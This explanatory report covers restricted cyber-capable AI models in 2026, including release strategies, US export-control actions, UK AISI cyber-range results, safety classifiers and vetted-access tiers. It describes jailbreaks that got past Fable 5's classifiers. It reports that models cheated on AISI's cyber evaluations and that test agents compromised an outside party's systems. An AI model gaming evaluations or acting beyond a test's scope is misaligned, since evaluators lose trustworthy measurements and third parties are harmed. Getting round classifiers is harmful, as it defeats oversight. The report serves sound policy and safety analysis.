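# Restricted cyber-capable AI models: whether to distribute them or hold them back, and how export controls apply

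## What does it mean for a developer to hold back a cyber-capable model?

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find or exploit software flaws at or near the level of skilled human experts. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each built a model that it judged too good at this to offer to everyone without limits. Each company then restricted who could use its model, or what most users could do with it. The difficulty is that the same skill is useful for both defense and attack. A hospital can use such a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that an attacker can use it to find the same flaws and shut the hospital down.

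### From flaw to patch

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its makers never intended. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a flaw to attack a system. A patch is the corrected code that the makers send out. A zero-day is a flaw that the makers do not yet know about and so cannot patch.

One example from July 2026 involved two flaws in WordPress, the program behind roughly a third of the world's websites. WordPress accepts several requests in one batch. It checked their permissions in one pass and carried them out in another, tracking them in parallel lists. A malformed request put the lists out of step, so one request ran under the permission check meant for another. The second flaw let an outsider send commands to the site's database. Together, the flaws let a stranger take over a standard WordPress site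 without a password.

Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, found the two flaws by using an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to search the code. According to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), the search took about ten hours and $25 of computing. The company sells early warning of such flaws, so it has an incentive to dramatize the story, but WordPress also credits Kues with the report. He told WordPress's makers privately, and they published a patch on 17 July and pushed it to many sites through automatic updates.

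The patch ended the zero-day, but site owners then had to install it before attackers could exploit the flaws, because anyone can compare the corrected code with the old code and work out what was wrong. The first attacks came about 90 minutes after the patch, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), an account by a University of Texas security centre. Searchlight Cyber dates the mass campaigns to 19 July. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *WordPress security advisory (AV26-723)* (2026) records that by 21 July the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added both flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to use.

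Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day: the makers have published a fix, but many owners have not installed it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the patch as "a roadmap to the bug" and think N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. (They work at Anthropic, and the model in their title is the one that company held back in April.)

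Before Kues reported the flaw, he took the same steps in the same order as a criminal would have. He read the code, suspected a mistake, tested the suspicion on a private copy, and built a working exploit. Defenders often can't skip that last step. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD where someone reading the code might well have concluded that a standard protection would block any attack. Only the attempt to write an exploit showed that the protection did not apply at that spot. They also report that Anthropic never trained the model specifically to hack. The ability came with general gains in coding and reasoning, and the gains that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A developer therefore cannot easily build a model that has only the defensive skills.

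After the steps that attacker and defender share, the defender still has more to do. Someone must report the flaw, the software's makers must write and test a patch, and then thousands or millions of owners must install it, while the attacker needs only one who hasn't. Sometimes this goes well. Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. OpenBSD (2026) published a three-line patch on 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic announced the find, so people who installed patches automatically were already protected when the news broke, as heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* notes.

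Attackers seem to have found a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, weeks or months before any friendly researcher did. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero-day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) calculates that they could have used it for up to 64 days before a patch existed. The case for holding back a cyber-capable model is that friendly researchers might then find flaws before attackers more often, as they did with OpenBSD.

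### The choices open to a developer

A developer's options for a finished model depend on where its weights are. Weights are the billions of learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Most people who use AI never have the weights. They have remote access, which means they send a request over the internet to the provider's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back.

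The most cautious course is to keep the model inside the company, which denies it to every outside attacker but also to every outside defender. This still carries risk. In August 2026, OpenAI had an unfinished model called Astra that it suspected of very strong hacking abilities. That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as their abilities grow. The company had recently seen this danger in what it calls the Hugging Face incident, when AI agents taking one of its hacking tests compromised an outside party's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it tightened its own security.

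A developer can instead offer restricted access, admitting only users whom it or a government has approved. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected companies and maintainers of important software through Project Glasswing. Approved defenders get the model early, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and anyone who isn't approved can't use it.

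A developer can also release the model to everyone with safeguards around it. The main safeguard is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and intervenes when it flags one as dangerous. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 this way on 9 June 2026. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, an older, weaker model answers instead, and the user is notified of the switch. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict and admitted that they would flag harmless requests too, but said they intervene in under 5% of sessions.

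A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak extracts a particular piece of help in particular circumstances, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak. It aims to keep them narrow or expensive and to catch the people who use them, which is why it keeps records of all Fable traffic for 30 days. How one judges such a launch depends heavily on whether one accepts that standard. If a single working jailbreak is enough to rule out a launch, then on Anthropic's account no developer could launch any model.

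In practice, developers combine a general launch with restricted access. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, it also offered vetted users Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted. OpenAI chose a similar split after its delay. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a general launch, with advanced security work open at first only to a small group of testers. So "holding back a model" has mostly come to mean withholding some of its abilities from most people, and the argument is about which abilities to withhold and from whom.

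Until recently, developers commonly launched models without such safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, had no classifiers that blocked hacking requests. It was good at spotting flaws, but Carlini and colleagues found that it almost never turned one into a working exploit unaided, so the lack of classifiers mattered less.

The most open choice is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, study it, modify it and run it on their own machines, without needing approval or having a provider read their traffic. This helps small defenders who would never make a list of trusted partners, but it helps attackers equally. Because classifiers run alongside the model on the provider's servers, anyone running their own copy can leave them out.

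A developer can reverse all of these choices except the publication of weights. For example, Anthropic switched off remote access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer within hours of a government order. On 1 July it switched them back on (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A developer that has published weights can take down its own download page, but it can't delete the copies other people have already downloaded.

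A developer can withdraw access to a model, but any exploits that users have already obtained from it will work until someone patches the flaws. Users can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train a rival model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts. Still, an unsure developer can begin with a few users and widen access as it learns more, whereas it cannot withdraw weights once it has published them.

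OpenAI tried this narrow-first approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-writing model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full weights nine months after the announcement, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, several other groups had rebuilt the model, including two graduate students with no background in the field. Nobody feared that GPT-2 would break into computers, so its harmless outcome is weak evidence about hacking, but how quickly outsiders rebuilt it matters for any plan to gain time by withholding a model.

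### Export control and the dispute of 2026

The US government entered this field through export control, which requires companies to get a licence before they send abroad, or share with foreigners, any goods, software or technology that the government has decided could help an adversary. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian items that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules also apply inside the country. If a firm in California discloses controlled technology to one of its engineers who is a foreign citizen without permanent residence, the law calls the disclosure a "release" and treats it as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without writing a new general rule,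 by sending it an "is informed" letter that specifies the export and takes effect immediately. Until 2026, Rozenshtein notes, export controls related to AI dealt almost entirely with computer chips.

The present dispute began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview and stated that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic hoped to offer models of that class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers. It released one about two months later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to launching publicly.

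On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that by then Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

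The episode left three questions open, and the most basic is whether to restrict these models at all. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could gain more in the short run if developers release the models carelessly. More than 100 security experts and executives took a different view in an open letter during the shutdown, described in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They called Anthropic's models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws and put Chinese models only months behind American ones, so they argued that a ban deprives defenders of the models and barely slows their adversaries. Much of this disagreement is about facts, namely how far a restricted model is ahead of what attackers already have and whether defenders use the interval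 to get patches installed.

Export law fits model weights fairly well, since a file of weights is technology that someone can send abroad. But users of Fable 5 never received the weights, and Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

Finally, regulators must decide how much weight to give a developer's own warnings. In April Anthropic said publicly that AI models could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June it told government officials that they were overreacting to a jailbreak. These positions are consistent, since the first concerned a model's full abilities and the second concerned one narrow way around the safeguards, but officials who had believed the first were understandably slow to accept the second. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, and it also profits when customers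 believe the model is uniquely powerful. Developers will learn to stop giving warnings if regulators use every one against them, but regulators who dismiss warnings as advertising lose what may be the best information they have.

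## How much more can these models do than the tools attackers already have?

Keeping a model from attackers only helps if it would let them do something they can't already do. The gain from a restricted model is how much more often an attacker would succeed with it than with the best model or tool they can already get, given the same skill, money and supporting software. Even a dangerous model adds very little if attackers can download another that does the same. The gain can be large for one task and close to zero for another, and it shrinks each time somebody releases a comparable model.

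Much of the June quarrel over Fable 5 was about gain, since Anthropic said other public models could find the flaws that the jailbreak had revealed. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, observe that nobody had a shared way to say how much the jailbreak added to what public models could do anyway. (Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale on which a jailbreak that adds nothing to public tools scores zero.)

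### A small company network

The fullest public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In some of its tests, a model must break into one prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a human would need, and the hardest typically require ten years or more. No model could complete those expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

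Real break-ins take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

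The model took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The range was easier than a real target. The model started with access to the network, and AISI had put the weaknesses there for it to find. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

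On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that a second developer's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts. Riegler and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference too small to mean much. They conclude that abilities of this class had already spread, regardless of the limits on any one model.

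Three weeks probably underestimates the lead, though, because AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 had by then finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between 6 and 3 could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result also suggests that Mythos Preview was ahead.

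Even the larger lead did not last long on this test. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), looked at the range again for a joint report on a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By then, 107 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, four publicly launched closed-weight models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, so a member of the public could not simply have repeated the result.

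In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the successes behind its scores may be partly due to shortcuts. The scores also depend on spending. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens could expect better results.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

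Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and about exploiting them.

The models' ability to build exploits did jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the two models appeared in the same month, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 equals roughly four months of ordinary progress, but the intervals overlap, so that estimate is very uncertain.

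This seems to conflict with the near tie that AISI reported in April, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that the early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a later, much stronger version. The second is that many of the tests had become too easy to show how far apart two models are, because both can score close to the maximum. AISI had the same problem with its narrow tasks, where Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time. A tie on such a test is weak evidence of equal ability, so there is reason to distrust the shortest estimates of the lead.

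The evidence is less clear for finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded, and the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Higher spending may help explain what looks like a large effect of Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort. Companies that suddenly spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them, perhaps even with an older model.

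The most telling case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. This suggests that those tools had already caught most of what Mythos Preview could catch, but curl is only one program and has been audited unusually well. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognizing a flaw that somebody has already described is easier than finding it unprompted in a large program, so that claim is not enough evidence on its own.

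Epoch AI does see an advantage in sorting possible flaws. Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at judging how serious a flaw is, and it raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by building the exploit, which saves human time. Early users' reports were more mixed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw false alarms about 30% of the time across the several new models it was using, though the rate fell after it adapted them to its own systems. XBOW, another security company, found that Mythos was too literal and sometimes overstated the importance of a finding.

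If Epoch AI is right, restricting these models mainly denies attackers help with turning a known flaw into a working exploit. They could already find many flaws with older models and read about others in published patches.

### A hardened network

AISI had said in April that it could not judge how Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended network. It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately include a way in.

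AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The newer model was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI observed both models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

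Three conditions limit what this result shows. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also stresses. The missing defenders matter a great deal, since a real company has many hours to notice an intruder. Because of the extra access, the result doesn't prove that the models could have started from nothing. The disabled safeguards are less of an objection here, because the abilities that need measuring are the unguarded ones, which a developer withholds from most users.

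No one knows how long this lead will last. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but says it expects to test other developers' models. OpenAI's own models changed quickly. GPT-5.6 was new at the end of June, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra less than five months later, in the second week of November.

### What anyone can download

For most attackers, the realistic alternative to a restricted model is an open-weight model, one whose weights are published. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

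AISI measures how far an open model lags by finding the closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between their launches. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, launched in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February, a gap of four months. On the ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, launched in November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

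How much attackers gain from a model also depends on its price. At list prices, one full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was clearly weaker on the ranges, but an attacker could buy about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. An attacker who doesn't care which company they hack may prefer having more attempts to having a stronger model.

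The joint AISI and CAISI report of 23 July covered Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had launched it a week earlier and later published the weights, as TechInformed confirmed. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, so an open-weight model could complete that range less than four months after Mythos Preview. But on average it reached step 17, about where Opus 4.6 had been in February, while the leading American models averaged 28.5.

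The difference was larger for exploits. On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, the leading American models built an exploit giving full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 built none. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the restricted models moved ahead specifically in building exploits.

| Ability | First model to show it | Model that caught up | Length of lead |
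|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing The Last Ones at least once | Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | GPT-5.5, result reported 30 April | 23 days |
| The same, with open weights | Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | Kimi K3, result reported 23 July | 107 days |
| Finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Publicly launched closed models, reported 23 July | At most 107 days |
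| Full-control exploits on the browser benchmark | Leading American models | No match from Kimi K3 in July | Still open in July |
| Solving Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported 1 December | No results yet for other developers | Unknown |

These dates are those of announcements and test reports, so each figure could be off by some weeks.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and would match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. These dates are extrapolations, and AISI warns that the lag does not predict whether open models will reproduce April's jumps. Kimi K3's score of zero on full-control exploits is a reason to take that warning seriously.

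Some commentators think open models are already good enough for attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was not very skilled, and investigators at OALABS Research learned his name because he edited his own résumé on a hacked server he was using for attacks. The models supplied most of the technique and seldom refused his requests. Uren argues that by June the hacker could have done the same with a free model on his own computer, and that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals will therefore fail.

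The example supports a narrower conclusion than Uren draws. It shows that a restricted model adds little to ordinary hacking, which exploits old, well-known weaknesses, but not that it adds little to attacks on up-to-date software. Uren also concedes that open models could not yet run a fully automated campaign on request.

The NCSC's observations of real attacks are consistent with this. In November it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, none of the weaknesses involved were new, and the tools gave attackers more speed, scale and persistence but no abilities beyond those a typical attacker could already get. Attacks that use novel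 exploits are harder to notice, so the NCSC's observations can't rule out that some groups are doing more.

### The model and the software around it

Riegler and colleagues object to comparing models by themselves, because a model carries out attacks through a harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, breaks up the job and checks the results. They think evaluators often credit the model with what the harness did, and that restricting one model therefore controls less than regulators suppose.

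In one experiment, researchers planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and built a pipeline to find them around a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop. The full pipeline found all nine, almost entirely because of its conventional analysis tools. Without the pipeline's hand-crafted parts, the model triggered none of the flaws with a crash, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

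This gap is striking, but it comes from an extreme case. The model was tiny, and the researchers had revised the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws. As they acknowledge, the perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the pipeline would perform on other software. They also didn't test a larger model in the same pipeline, so they don't claim that the harness matters more than the model.

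Better evidence for the general point comes from AgentFlow, a system by another group that Riegler and colleagues cite. It automatically searches for better harnesses. Using an open-weight model, it found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, two of which were critical. The search ran on 192 processors for seven days, which a government or a rich criminal group could manage but a hobbyist could not. Comparisons that test models only in a fixed, simple harness will not account for attackers with these resources.

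Riegler and colleagues also show how a careless measure can exaggerate the danger of a jailbreak. They ran 225 automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and an AI judge rated 40% of them successful. One of the researchers then read the answers and found no usable harmful instructions in any of them. The judge had counted well-organized refusals as compliance. Only one person checked the answers, and automated graders using a published rubric rated between 2% and 12% of them harmful, but even 12% is far below the judge's figure. A government that acts on a report of a jailbreak could be relying on a similarly inflated figure.

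One reply to the harness argument is that a stronger model raises what any harness can achieve. The security company Irregular ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra through the same suites of tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on the suite that uses real software and hardware, success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. On a separate suite of complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%. The results on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and its successors always succeeded, also support this reply.

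Both sides can be right, because the harness and the model multiply each other's effect. Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions gain some time and call them necessary but not sufficient. They add that a developer's tests show only what its own harness could get out of the model, and an outsider with a better harness may get more. The measured gain is therefore a lower bound on what a skilled attacker would gain, and not knowing how much more that could be gives a developer some reason to limit access first.

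## How do developers limit who can use them?

Anthropic and OpenAI block most hacking work in their public models, but let security workers apply for versions with fewer blocks. Anthropic began with a stricter arrangement in which it chose every participating organisation itself.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders "a head start" before other equally capable models appeared. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might launch them without safeguards. It is unclear whether owners can install enough patches in that time, but the plan works best if the first users are organisations whose patches protect many others.

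The first users mostly fit that description. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They all used the model remotely for their own defensive work. It cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, though Anthropic set aside credits to cover much of this. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

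On 2 June Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

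For Glasswing, Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, a criterion that favours large suppliers. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

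By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. InfoQ (2026) reports a different count for the model, 23,019 issues of which 6,202 were high or critical, so the two figures probably cover different sets of software. Neither figure counts repairs, and Anthropic gave no total for flaws fixed. It said that the slow part was now checking, reporting and patching the findings. Many partners were also using the model to write patches and to check new code before shipping it. Until the patches are out, though, each partner holds a list of its own unfixed flaws that would be valuable to a thief.

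### One model, two products

In the same post of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to offer this class of model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5 and said the safeguards were robust enough. It had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch, so the work was presumably almost finished when it wrote the 2 June post. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch.

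Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, a less guarded version of Fable 5, to Glasswing partners. The two models differ mostly in their classifiers, and Anthropic has since published the rules these classifiers use to sort requests. Both models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to fix a known bug, then to search her code for unknown flaws, and then to write an exploit for one of them. The classifiers check each request and the model's reply. Fixing a known bug counts as benign, as do reading security logs and taking apart captured malware, so Fable should answer the first request.

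A request to find a flaw is harder to classify. If other widely available models could find the same flaw, Anthropic calls the request "low-risk dual use" and intends to allow many such requests, but it still blocks a large fraction of them. If only a top expert could find the flaw, Anthropic calls the request "high-risk" and aims to block it. The classifier has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, perhaps before anyone has found it, and the right answer can change when a competitor releases a better model.

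Writing the exploit is also high-risk, and Fable's classifiers should block it. But penetration testers write exploits every day for companies that hire them to attack their systems. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who does it and whether the system's owner has agreed, and the text of a request can't prove either. Anthropic also has a fourth category, prohibited use, for work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware or the sabotage of water supplies.

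When a request to Fable is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. It also has safeguards, so a programmer who asked for an exploit may still not get one. Customers who call Fable from their own software must set up this fallback themselves. Otherwise, their blocked requests presumably go unanswered.

### The safety margin and its cost

A classifier can let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one, and making it stricter reduces the first mistake but increases the second. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of requests that it believes are probably harmless. The company calls this band the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets slightly past the classifier will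 often unlock only work inside the margin, which is unlikely to do harm.

The safeguards also catch some harmless requests, and this became more common after the government's order of 12 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify flaws it should have declined to look for. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

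Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions probably understates the burden on defenders. It is an average across all Fable users, most of whom never ask about security, so the rate could be much higher among those who do. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

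Even with the wide margin, Anthropic says fully preventing jailbreaks is probably impossible. It reports that outsiders offered a reward for breaking Fable's safeguards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. However, UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. That result deserves more weight than the partner's single-request test, since a determined attacker would keep working on a model over a long exchange.

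Later in June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated flatly that people had already bypassed the restriction. Anthropic disputed one researcher's claim of this kind, telling SecurityWeek that the researcher had got the model to continue after it refused but had not disabled the classifiers, which run separately. The distinction is fair, because a model's refusals come from its training, and someone who gets around them still has to get the request and the answer past the classifiers. But it addresses only that researcher's claim, and the Amazon researchers did get something past both the model's refusals and the classifiers.

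Classifiers are also weak against an attacker who splits a job into many innocent-looking requests. This is the main reason Anthropic keeps its 30-day records, even of traffic that reaches the models through other companies' clouds. Its staff can search them for patterns across requests and for harmless work that the classifiers wrongly blocked. The company says it logs every time a person looks at the records, deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases, and doesn't train models on them.

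Some businesses have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data. Eligible businesses can keep those terms until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors records stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic has less information for investigating problems that involve these customers.

### Applying for the blocked abilities

The text of a request can't show who is asking, so both companies check the person or organisation. OpenAI was already doing this by June under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 for tasks such as reviewing and patching code. Approved applicants got looser safeguards for defensive work, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. OpenAI reviewed each application, and a contract alone did not give a customer access to the cyber model. It also barred customers from reselling their access or building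 it into products for others.

In August OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards from the general model. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI trains specially for security work, which at that time meant GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI compared the tiers on requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its outer safeguards on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes those safeguards. The difference is small because OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose the requests, so these percentages measure the gap between the tiers, not how often an ordinary defender meets a refusal.

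GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Daybreak Blue also outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber on one hard test of exploit building within the standard step limit. The general model therefore already has much of the underlying skill, and a good part of what Daybreak Red restricts is a readiness to comply.

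Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which it rebuilt in October. The program has three tiers, each covering Mythos models as well as the less capable Opus and Sonnet models (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
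| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit building | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

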